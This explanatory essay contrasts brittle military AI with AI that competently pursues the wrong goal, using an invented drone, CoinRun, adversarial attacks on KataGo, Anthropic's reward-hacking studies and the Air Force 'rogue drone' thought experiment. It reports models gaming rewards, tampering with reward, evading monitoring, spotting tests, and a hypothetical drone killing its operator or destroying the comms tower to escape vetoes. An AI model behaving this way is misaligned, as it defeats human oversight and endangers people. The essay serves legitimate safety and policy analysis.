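# Brittle AI and AI That Competently Pursues the Wrong Goal: How Defence Policy Treats Two Different Risks

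## Two ways a military AI system can fail

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify targets in images, sort intelligence, plan operations and steer uncrewed vehicles. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which engineers train a model on data until its outputs score well on a chosen measure, rather than writing a rule for every case. Such a system can fail because it breaks down outside the conditions of its training, or because it competently pursues a goal nobody wanted. A safeguard against one failure may do nothing to prevent the other, so it matters which one a directive or test manual is meant to address.

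A brittle system works in familiar conditions but tends to fail when conditions change or someone tries to fool it. For example, a program might recognise tanks in desert photographs but miss them in snow. Engineers call the difference between training conditions and conditions in use "distribution shift". The opposite of brittleness is robustness, the ability to keep performing under varied conditions, including ones outside the intended range.

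Excessive competence is the capable pursuit of a goal the users did not intend. The fault lies in the goal rather than the skill, but the skill makes that fault dangerous. Researchers more often speak of misalignment, where alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the objectives its developers or users intend, but they do not all define the term in the same way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contrasts two definitions. Some philosophers call a goal misaligned when it is undesirable from a human point of view, while Joe Carlsmith reserves the term for unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. "Loss of control" is a related term, though *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control of AI in many ways that involve no misalignment. Carlsmith's definition is the most useful for reading defence documents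 because it ties the behaviour to a cause. For example, a drone that crashes in fog does something unintended, but it is not misaligned in his sense if its objective is sound.

Conflation, finally, means treating the two failures as one, either in words or by applying a safeguard for one as if it covered both.

### A drone that looks for missile launchers

The following example and its numbers are invented. An army wants a reconnaissance drone that finds missile launchers and reports how many there are. The valley below the drone holds 20 launchers, but the commander does not know this.

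Version A is brittle. It finds 19 of the 20 launchers (95 percent) in clear weather but 12 (60 percent) in smoke, because its developers trained it mostly on clear images.

Version B has the same camera and recognition software, but its developers trained its flight control by trial and error, awarding one point for every confirmed sighting, including repeat sightings of the same launcher. Returning to a known launcher is much faster than searching for a new one, so the system learned to find one launcher, circle it, and use all 100 of the flight's photographs on it. In smoke the software confirms a launcher in 60 of those photographs, and the commander, reading "60 sightings", plans for 60 launchers.

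Now the army buys better recognition software, which raises the success rate in smoke from 60 to 80 percent. Version A reports 16 launchers instead of 12, which halves its shortfall from 8 to 4. Version B reports 80 sightings instead of 60, which raises its overcount from 40 to 60, though it has still located only one launcher. Even software that could tell one launcher from another would not fix version B by itself as long as the score did not reflect the difference, so the developers have to change what they count.

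Four questions come out of the comparison, and a reader can put them to any document that describes an AI failure.

| Question | Version A (brittle) | Version B (wrong goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Does more capability help or hurt? | It helps: the shortfall drops from 8 to 4 | It hurts: the overcount rises from 40 to 60 |
| Are the errors scattered, or do they push one way? | Mostly scattered: the drone misses different launchers on different passes | They push one way: each repeat raises the count |
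| Does the system accept correction? | Yes: training on smoky images improves it | Only if the developers change the score; more training on the old score strengthens the circling |
| Would an ordinary test reveal the fault? | Yes, once testers fly it in smoke | Not if testers grade it on sightings, where it gets top marks |

A system might also resist correction, which is more alarming. Version B would leave the valley if its operator ordered it to, because its training didn't affect how it responds to orders. A system that can plan, and that scores better the longer it runs, might disobey. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence for governments, lists resisting shutdown among the behaviours that misalignment could produce.

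### How a system comes to have the wrong goal

Version B is a case of specification gaming, also known as reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student copying a classmate's homework to get the mark. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a robotic claw that was rewarded for grabbing a ball by people watching through a camera. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) attributes the problem to designers having to write down a simplified stand-in for what they want. It distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification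 (the stand-in) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). For version B, these are "find all the launchers", "collect confirmed sightings" and "circle the nearest one".

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the score is right. A system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose the army repairs version B so that each launcher counts once, but in every training flight a fuel truck stood beside the launcher. Finding trucks earned the same points as finding launchers, so the drone may have learned to find trucks. If so, over a valley where the crews park their trucks a mile from the launchers, it will competently track the trucks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for using the term. The system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and its behaviour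 there must fit some other goal, so a drone that merely gets lost does not qualify. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent ignored a coin and went to where the coin had been during training. In another, an agent earned rewards by opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agent kept collecting keys it had no boxes for. The paper argues that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than a plain breakdown, because an agent that keeps its abilities can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states.

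### Three claimed differences, and how well they hold

The most direct argument that defence agencies should treat the two failures separately comes from *Off Target*, a March 2026 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. It begins with ordinary unreliability, such as the 1991 timing error in a Patriot missile battery that let an Iraqi Scud through at Dhahran, killing 28 American soldiers. Incidents like that led to decades of investment in testing, which CNAS judges reasonably effective for conventional software. CNAS argues that misalignment differs from unreliability in that greater capability might make it worse, development may not expose it, and its errors are more likely to compound.

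CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things, so improving it only makes it better at finding them. The drone example shows the same behaviour, but it is invented and so isn't evidence. Ngo and colleagues explain how this could happen in a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that rates the predicted result. Better prediction will probably reduce incompetent behaviour in new settings. But if the rating part is skewed, better prediction could make things worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some evidence of this danger, citing early findings that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviours that their training mistakenly rewards.

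This tendency has exceptions. CNAS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, after releasing models with pronounced reward hacking, released more capable ones that misbehaved less because their developers had worked on the problem. The effect also depends on which system becomes more capable. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list better capabilities first among their remedies for an AI system's honest mistakes. Against misalignment they rely on oversight, training, access control and monitoring, and they expect more capable AI to improve monitoring. A sharper camera on version B inflates the count, but the same camera on a second drone that checks version B's reports would expose the inflated count.

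CNAS's argument about visibility is a weaker way to separate the two failures, because both kinds of system can pass testing. CNAS says a misaligned system may do well in tests because its wrong objective happens to produce the right behaviour there. A brittle system can do well too. Version A would score 95 percent on a test range with good weather. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), imagine a skin cancer app that does very well in field tests and then misses cancers in Black patients, because its developers trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. Some wrong goals also show up early. Rudner and Toner note that the crudest cases usually become obvious well before deployment; they worry about subtle, slow ones that may show only over long periods or at large scale. *A Review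 of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adds that a badly misgeneralized goal often also spoils a system's performance, in which case nobody is likely to field it.

The two failures differ in how testers expose them. For version A, testers widen the conditions and keep the same measure of success. For version B, they need a new measure, such as a count of launchers they placed themselves, and for the truck-following drone they have to move the trucks. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, a problem that smoke does not pose. CNAS cites a set of misalignment tests in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor.

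The claim about compounding errors is the most contested. In CNAS's illustration, an imperfect logistics program wastes some supplies, while a misaligned one optimises for the wrong thing day after day until it opens a systematic weakness. This assumes that misaligned systems fail consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently language models fail. They ran models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini on the same questions at least 30 times each, and split the error into two parts:

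error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of the answers around their own average. Error-incoherence, the paper's term, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where every run goes wrong in the same way, to 1, where the failures have no common direction. Errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took longer chains of action, whether on science questions, software repairs or safety questionnaires. In one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal steadily. If so, CNAS has overstated the danger of compounding.

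The paper's findings leave out a large class of cases, including version B, because its tasks had clear right answers and so left little room for a badly chosen objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the objective is poor, this flaw would account for most of the error as growing capability reduces the other sources. Critics on the forum LessWrong went further. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* objects that the paper measures incoherence as a share of error rather than an amount, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as highly incoherent, which hardly shows that it is safe. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. In reply, members of the research team agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. They still thought errors that vary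 from run to run were preferable, and they accepted that a broken model which always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

That concession affects the question about scattered errors, as the drone example shows. Suppose version A spots each of the 20 launchers in smoke with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others. Its count averages 12, which is 8 too low, so the squared bias is 64. The variance is 20 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 4.8, which is only 7 percent of the total error of 68.8. Version A misses different launchers on each pass, yet its count is too low nearly every time, even though it has no wrong goal. A consistent error is thus weak evidence of a faulty objective. The evidence is stronger if the error raises the system's score, as version B's overcount does. Version A's undercount lowers its score.

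### Robustness, specification and assurance

Policy writers also draw on an older division of AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) separated accidents caused by a wrong objective from those with other causes, including distribution shift. A year later, Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) turned this distinction into a test, using small simulated worlds in which the agent sees a reward while a hidden performance function records what the designers want. The problem is one of specification if the two differ, and of robustness if they match but the agent still fails. In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind published a scheme with a third category, assurance, which was announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). Georgetown's CSET then took up the scheme for a policy audience. In its wording, robustness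 keeps a system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, specification makes its behaviour match the designer's intentions, and assurance lets human operators analyse and understand it. Assurance is the means by which people notice either kind of failure, so it is not a third way of failing in the sense used here.

Arnold and Toner illustrate the distinction with a hypothetical program that switches power stations on and off to earn a utility the most money. An engineer elsewhere accidentally feeds it simulated data showing a glut of electricity, and it shuts down several plants and blacks out a region. The utility installs a new version that discards obviously false data. A few months later, during a heat wave, the software responds to every price change until dozens of turbines break, because its objective leaves out wear on the equipment. The fix made after the first failure was sensible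 but had no bearing on the second. Even so, the brief opens by calling machine learning "profoundly fragile" and uses that word for every type of failure it later distinguishes. The analysis is clear, but an official who reads only the summary would come away thinking about brittleness.

The old scheme also fits goal misgeneralization awkwardly. By the 2017 test, the truck-following drone has a robustness problem, since its reward matched what the army wanted. Shah, Varma and colleagues likewise call goal misgeneralization a specific form of robustness failure. A rule that demands robustness would therefore cover the drone on paper, but a tester who checks only that it still flies, steers and recognises objects would pass it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the reduction of hazards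 in deployment, so the problem of steering a system has its own heading, alignment.

### Sabotage and misuse

A system can be brittle or pursue the wrong goal without an enemy's involvement. CNAS stresses that misalignment can emerge from training without an adversary. Sabotage requires someone to tamper with the system, for example by planting a hidden trigger in a model. A sabotaged system may behave just like a misaligned one, and CNAS notes that many of the same tools detect and limit both problems, but an investigation of sabotage has to look for a culprit. Tricking a system from outside is closer to exploiting brittleness. Arnold and Toner imagine insurgents who paint patterns on vehicle roofs so that an American targeting program mistakes school buses for enemy vehicles. The painting is an attack, but the program's susceptibility to it is brittleness, which engineers can work on without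 knowing who the attackers are.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues sort risks largely by who, if anyone, intends harm: the user in misuse, the AI system in misalignment, and nobody in mistakes. They call a system misaligned if it "knowingly" acts against the developer's intent, though they use the word broadly enough to include biases learned in training. Rudner and Toner observe that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. If a drone finds every launcher for a commander planning an unlawful strike, that is misuse, because the drone is neither brittle nor misaligned with its user.

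Short accounts of military AI tend to list these problems together. CNAS (2026), introducing an article for *Foreign Policy* in April, mentions novel failure modes, vulnerability to hacking and a tendency to scheme against users in a single sentence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, is more careful in *AI Decision Support Systems*. It names adversarial compromise, corrupt or outdated data, and misalignment as separate sources of error in software that advises on the use of force. Outdated data should be listed separately because it can cause errors even when the software works exactly as its developers built it. If version A compares its photographs with last year's map and marks a farm as a launcher site, the army may need to update the map rather than the software.

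## Evidence that one system can fail in both ways

Version B of the drone already has both faults. It circles one launcher because its score rewards repeat sightings, and it uses the same recognition software as version A, which works poorly in smoke. The army could fix the score so that each launcher counts once, buy better software, or do both. Suppose the fixed score makes the drone fly over all 20 launchers, as version A does. Its reports in smoke would then be as follows.

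| | Old software (60 percent in smoke) | New software (80 percent in smoke) |
|---|---|---|
| Old score | Reports 60, having located 1 | Reports 80, having located 1 |
| Repaired score | Reports 12 | Reports 16 |

Installing new software without repairing the score makes the count worse, while repairing only the score still leaves the commander eight launchers short. One system can have both faults, so an investigator who finds one has no reason to stop looking for the other. The drone is invented, but researchers have found each fault in real systems, and sometimes both in the same system.

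### The agent that ran past the coin

The coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, giving it 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the team then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

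To find out what the agent had learned instead, the team looked at its two parts, one that chooses moves and one that predicts how much reward is coming. The predictions were highest at the end of the level, and seeing a coin did not discernibly change them. The team then made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, even though the predicted reward peaked just before it. The part that chooses moves had apparently learned to move right, while the part that predicts reward had learned to value getting to the wall. The team inferred these goals from the agent's behaviour and allows that others might fit.

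The levels varied widely in layout, but this did not help because the coin was always in the same place. When the team placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that learned the right goal by continuing to train in the new levels without any information about reward there. Small changes do not always work. In a maze where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped using the corner as a guide. The equivalent fix for the truck-following drone would be to train it with trucks parked away from the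 launchers. Training it in many kinds of weather would make it less brittle but would not correct its goal.

In a second maze, a single agent showed both failures. The team trained it to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, competently pursuing a goal the team had not intended. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner, which is a plain breakdown.

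Langosco and colleagues also showed that a calculation can tell the two failures apart in a toy world. They constructed paths across a 20-by-20 grid and calculated whether each was better explained by a traveller heading for a particular square or by a device with fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. The probability that the path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. The method needs a list of every goal the system might have, and the computation soon becomes unmanageable in larger worlds, so testers cannot simply apply it to a drone.

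### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

The coin agent was a modest program, but research on Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, is strong evidence that very capable systems can be brittle too. In 2022 the best publicly available Go program was KataGo, which plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained purely to beat it. This attacker could test positions on a copy of KataGo but had no access to its internal settings. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when it used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

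The attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

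KataGo has superhuman skill, but it fails here because it is brittle. Its goal is not at fault, since its training rewarded winning, as its developers wanted, and the blunder loses the game. Extra skill only partly makes up for the brittleness. The attacker's win rate fell to 82 percent when KataGo used a million search steps per move and to 72 percent at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Each figure is based on only 50 games, so either could easily be off by ten percentage points.

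Before the team discovered the ring, they had trained an attacker that got KataGo, when it played without search, to pass too soon and end the game while behind. The team blocked this with a hand-written rule, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected program, which learned to use the ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already begun adding ring positions to the program's training. The second put a program through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program trained against them. The third was a new program built on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old design was the source of the weakness. The team then trained fresh attackers against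 each program. In the games reported in the last column, the programs under attack used 65,536 search steps per move.

| Defence | Games lost to attacks it had already met, or to the original attacker | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | None | 56 percent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A low single-digit percentage | 42 percent |
| Different network design | 2.5 percent (at 512 steps) | 78 percent |

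The new attackers in the table all used some variant of the ring. The variants look much alike to a human player and are no harder to defend against, but training a program against one variant did not reliably protect it against the next. Another attacker won 91 percent of its games at 512 search steps with a quite different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

The defences did make attacks require more computing. One attacker beat the nine-round program in 81 percent of games at 512 steps but in only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, though in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

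How far this carries over to weapons is uncertain. An enemy adapts, as the new attackers did, but may have no copy of the program to practise on. Wang and colleagues tested their attacker against two other superhuman programs it had never played, and it won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of games. They also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Even so, a defence ministry cannot assume that a very capable system is hard to fool. Go should be one of the easier settings in which to achieve robustness, since the rules are fixed and the attacker can only place stones or pass.

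### Splitting error into a consistent part and a scattered part

Both of those lines of research concern programs that play a single game. *Hot Mess* (Hägele and colleagues) gives the most direct measurement of how the two kinds of failure mix in general-purpose language models. It splits error into bias² (the consistent part) and variance (the scattered part). The two parts add up to the total error, so one model can have both. Suppose two programs each classify a photograph of a tank ten times, choosing between "tank", "truck", "bus" and "tractor". Each is right four times. The first program labels it "truck" the other six times, while the second labels it "truck", "bus" and "tractor" twice each.

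The Brier score, a standard scoring rule, counts the program's chosen label as 1 and the others as 0, then adds up the squared differences from the correct answer. A right answer scores 0, and a wrong one scores 2 because the program is off by 1 on both "tank" and the label it chose. Both programs are wrong 60 percent of the time, so both have an average score of 1.2.

Bias measures how far a program's average answer is from the correct one, here "tank". The first program's average answer is 0.4 for "tank" and 0.6 for "truck", so its bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The second program's average answer is 0.4 for "tank" and 0.2 for each of the other three labels, so its bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The rest of each program's error is variance.

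| | Wrong answers all "truck" | Wrong answers spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bias² | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Share of error from variance | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Most common answer | "Truck" (wrong) | "Tank" (right) |

The last row matters for safeguards because running a program ten times and taking the most common answer gives the right answer with the second program but not with the first. Hägele and colleagues tested a version of this remedy by collecting 320 answers to each of a set of hard science questions from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and bias did not change. The remedy is also impractical for many real-world actions, such as firing a missile, because an operator cannot repeat them and average the results.

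Errors became more scattered as the models reasoned for longer, but this might be only because harder questions take longer. To check, the team compared runs on the same question. Errors were markedly more scattered in the longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, with about the same accuracy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that the questions may explain why errors scatter more in longer runs, because a long argument can plausibly end at more of the available answers than a short one can, whichever model produces it.

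The effect of model size is less clear. On the hardest questions, the larger Qwen3 models made less consistent errors because bias fell faster with size than variance did. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* replies that the results overall lean towards larger models making more consistent errors, as they did in the Gemma 3 family on four of the five groups of questions. Larger models generally made fewer errors, but increasing size did not reliably remove either bias or variance.

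### Do scattered errors make a wrong goal less of a worry?

The paper's idea goes back to Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that the usual fear of a superintelligent system with a wrong goal assumes the system would also be "supercoherent", pursuing that goal without wavering. Humans are intelligent but often pursue their goals inconsistently. A commenter on LessWrong made the argument more precise, saying that a system with strong skills and a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it can work out the best route to that goal and has little reason to vary it. If capable models fail in scattered ways instead, that is some evidence that they do not combine strong skills with a wrong goal.

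Consistent error also has other causes, as version A's undercount showed, and this weakens the argument. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger, which they took to suggest that models learn the right target before they learn to pursue it steadily. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* objects that the smaller models missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else.

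KataGo illustrates the objection. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, KataGo's average result against the original attacker at 4,096 search steps was 0.027. Its bias² was therefore 0.973², or about 0.947, and its variance was 0.027 × 0.973, or about 0.026, which is less than 3 percent of the error. By this measure KataGo's failure looks like steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but it is actually brittleness.

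Scatter can also mislead in the other direction. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is to vary one's moves at random, so an excellent player could count as highly incoherent. The LessWrong poster added that a deceptive system might look scattered and friendly while it was being measured. The research team thinks a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the system acts on its goal during the measurement, and it may not do so if it recognises the test.

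Hägele and colleagues defended the core of their claim, arguing that if a model strays from its training but its aims differ from one run to the next, its bad behaviour is less likely to add up over time. That seems right, and it is mildly reassuring about the models they tested, which date from mid-2025. It is much less reassuring about goals that training itself rewards, because the paper's tasks left little room for a badly chosen objective. In their blog post, they acknowledged that coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals "remains a problem" and concluded that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking.

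### When cheating in training spreads

Anthropic researchers had already studied where reward hacking can lead. In November 2025 they reported, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, that a model that learns to cheat in training can go on to misbehave much more widely. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error for a reward.)

In a later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 environments they knew contained loopholes. In simulated tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond its current task.

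Hacker-Opus had a narrow goal, much like version B's, of getting a high score on the current task, but it would carry out long sequences of harmful actions to get it. The *Hot Mess* results are therefore a poor reason to worry less about narrow goals. However, the researchers deliberately chose environments with loopholes, so the study shows what heavy exposure to cheating can do but provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has the same result. The cyberattacks were simulated, although other Claude models did gain access to real outside systems in four incidents that Anthropic has disclosed.

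Developers can reduce the cheating. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This progress needs careful checking, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies can leave this kind of spreading misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it. A model might then behave well in its developers' tests and badly when some detail of the situation changes. It would be failing in both ways, because it would have a wrong goal and the repair meant to correct that goal would be brittle.

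A monitor can also be brittle, and the Go research suggests why that is dangerous. The attackers beat KataGo by practising against a fixed version of it until they found a weakness. A model that scores better whenever a monitor misses its cheating is under similar pressure to find the monitor's blind spots. Developers would need to both close those blind spots and improve the model's goal, because closing them would not change what the model pursues, and an outsider could exploit any left open even if the model's goal were better.

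## The Air Force's rogue drone story and testimony to Congress

The best-known story about a military AI system with a wrong goal came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In May 2023 he told a conference in London about a drone that attacked its operator for getting in the way of its mission. Within days he said it had been a thought experiment. The story is still useful because it clearly illustrates excessive competence, and it reached the public alongside a warning about brittleness. Transcripts of US Senate hearings show in more detail what officials and their advisers fear, since they often record both the failure a witness had in mind and the safeguard the witness wanted.

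### From a talk in London to a correction

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, hosted the conference on 23 and 24 May and published highlights online. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), an article by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, quotes the society's account of Hamilton warning against relying too much on AI because it is easy to "trick and deceive". The society's summary then gives another warning, illustrated by the drone story, that AI finds unexpected strategies for reaching its goal.

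The software developer Willison (2023) copied the main passage to his blog on 1 June. In the passage, a drone in a "simulated test" had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final go or no-go. Training had "reinforced" destroying the sites as the preferred option. The AI decided that the human's refusals were interfering with its mission, so it attacked the operator. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, written for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, recounts the rest of the story, in which the drone, after further training not to kill the operator, destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

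News sites and social media presented the attack as a real test. Defence Connect's headline, *Skynet goes rogue*, referred to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, then denied that the service had run any such simulation and told Full Fact that Hamilton's comments "were meant to be anecdotal". On 2 June the society added a note to its website in which Hamilton admitted that he had misspoken. He said that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

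Full Fact corrected the facts but didn't distinguish the two warnings. Its article mentions the supposed test and the line about tricking AI in the same sentence, and leaves out the remark about unexpected strategies. A reader could easily take the drone as an example of AI that is easy to trick, even though nobody tricks it in the story.

### Which score would make the drone attack

The summary says only that training favoured destroying missile sites, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are ten sites and the drone earns 10 points for each one it destroys. It may strike any site unless the operator vetoes the strike, and the operator would veto four. If the drone obeys, it destroys six sites and scores 60. If it first kills the operator or destroys the tower, it receives no vetoes, destroys all ten sites and scores 100.

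| Scoring rule | Obey | Kill the operator first | Destroy the tower first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 200 for killing the operator | 60 | −100 | 100 |
| 10 points per site destroyed, except sites the operator vetoed | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 points per site destroyed with the operator's approval | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for killing the operator discourages that attack but leaves the tower as attractive a target as before. If the developers added a penalty for destroying the tower too, the drone might fly out of radio range or fire before the operator had time to answer. Each penalty discourages one way of getting round the veto, but the drone would still earn 40 extra points for any other.

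Withholding points for vetoed sites would not fix the problem, because the drone could still prevent vetoes by killing the operator. Awarding points only for approved strikes works in this example, because the drone would gain nothing by silencing the operator. But the drone might then learn to win approval by sending the operator misleading pictures, much as the robotic claw learned to hover in front of a camera. The story is therefore a case of specification gaming, in which each new scoring rule can have its own loophole.

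The developers could also change what the drone can do. In the story it fires at its own operator, which nobody can have approved, so its weapon did not depend on human permission. The "final go/no-go" was a message that the drone could disregard. If the weapon stayed locked until the operator released it, killing the operator would leave the drone unable to fire.

The drone recognises its targets, connects the vetoes with the person who sends them, and adapts when its developers change the score. It isn't brittle, because it turns on its operator without an enemy fooling it or conditions changing. Better recognition software would increase the reward for killing the operator. If the drone could find 15 sites instead of ten, and the operator still vetoed 40 percent of strikes, it would earn 90 points by obeying and 150 by killing the operator. The gain from the attack would rise from 40 points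 to 60.

The story requires unusual conditions. A drone that learns by trial and error would have to hit the operator or the tower during training and get a higher score as a result. The simulation would have to let the drone destroy both, and stop the vetoes when it did. A drone that could plan might predict this without trying it first, but it would need information about how its orders reached it. Full Fact notes that defence and AI experts consulted by the BBC were "very sceptical" of the first reports.

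### What the correction settles

The correction means that the story cannot be used as experimental evidence. The Air Force and Hamilton both say that no drone attacked anyone, even in a simulation. Full Fact found no evidence for the original version after Hamilton withdrew it, though it could not check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners may have run. It also found no further details about the thought experiment or who devised it.

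The correction does not settle whether a drone could behave this way. Hamilton maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to know that this was a "plausible outcome". He was right that the incentive can be identified without an experiment, as the table shows. But experiments are needed to learn whether a real system would find the opportunity, and how often. Anthropic's simulated tests of its reward-seeking model, Hacker-Opus, are much better evidence on that question than anything in Hamilton's talk.

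The official response also emphasised ethics, which does not address the failure in the story. According to the society's note, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, Hamilton said the example showed why the Air Force was committed to the ethical development of AI. Stefanek spoke of ethical and responsible use. The imaginary developers had no unethical purpose. They wanted a drone that destroyed missile sites and took orders, but they wrote a score that covered only the missile sites. A test in which the operator refused permission might have revealed the omission, which good intentions alone would not have done.

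### A general on robots nobody can control

Six years earlier, General Paul Selva had raised the question of control in Congress. Selva was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior post in the US armed forces, and was seeking a second term. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017) records his appearance on 18 July. Senator Gary Peters asked him about Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which was due to expire that year. As Peters described it, the Pentagon would not let any machine take lethal action without a human operator in the decision.

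Selva expected a "raucous debate" about that restriction and said he wanted to keep it. His main reasons were moral and legal. He said that Americans take their values to war and that the laws of war require force to be proportionate and to discriminate between targets. He therefore thought it would not be reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. He also warned against unleashing "a set of robots that we do not know how to control", a danger he thought was far in the future but needed immediate attention.

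Selva did not identify a cause in his warning, and either brittleness or a wrong goal could make a robot uncontrollable. IBTimes UK's headline, *Sentient killer robots could go rogue, warns top US general*, added sentience as a cause, although Selva had not mentioned it. In the CNAS press note *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2017) more accurately treated the remarks as a contribution to the debate on ethics.

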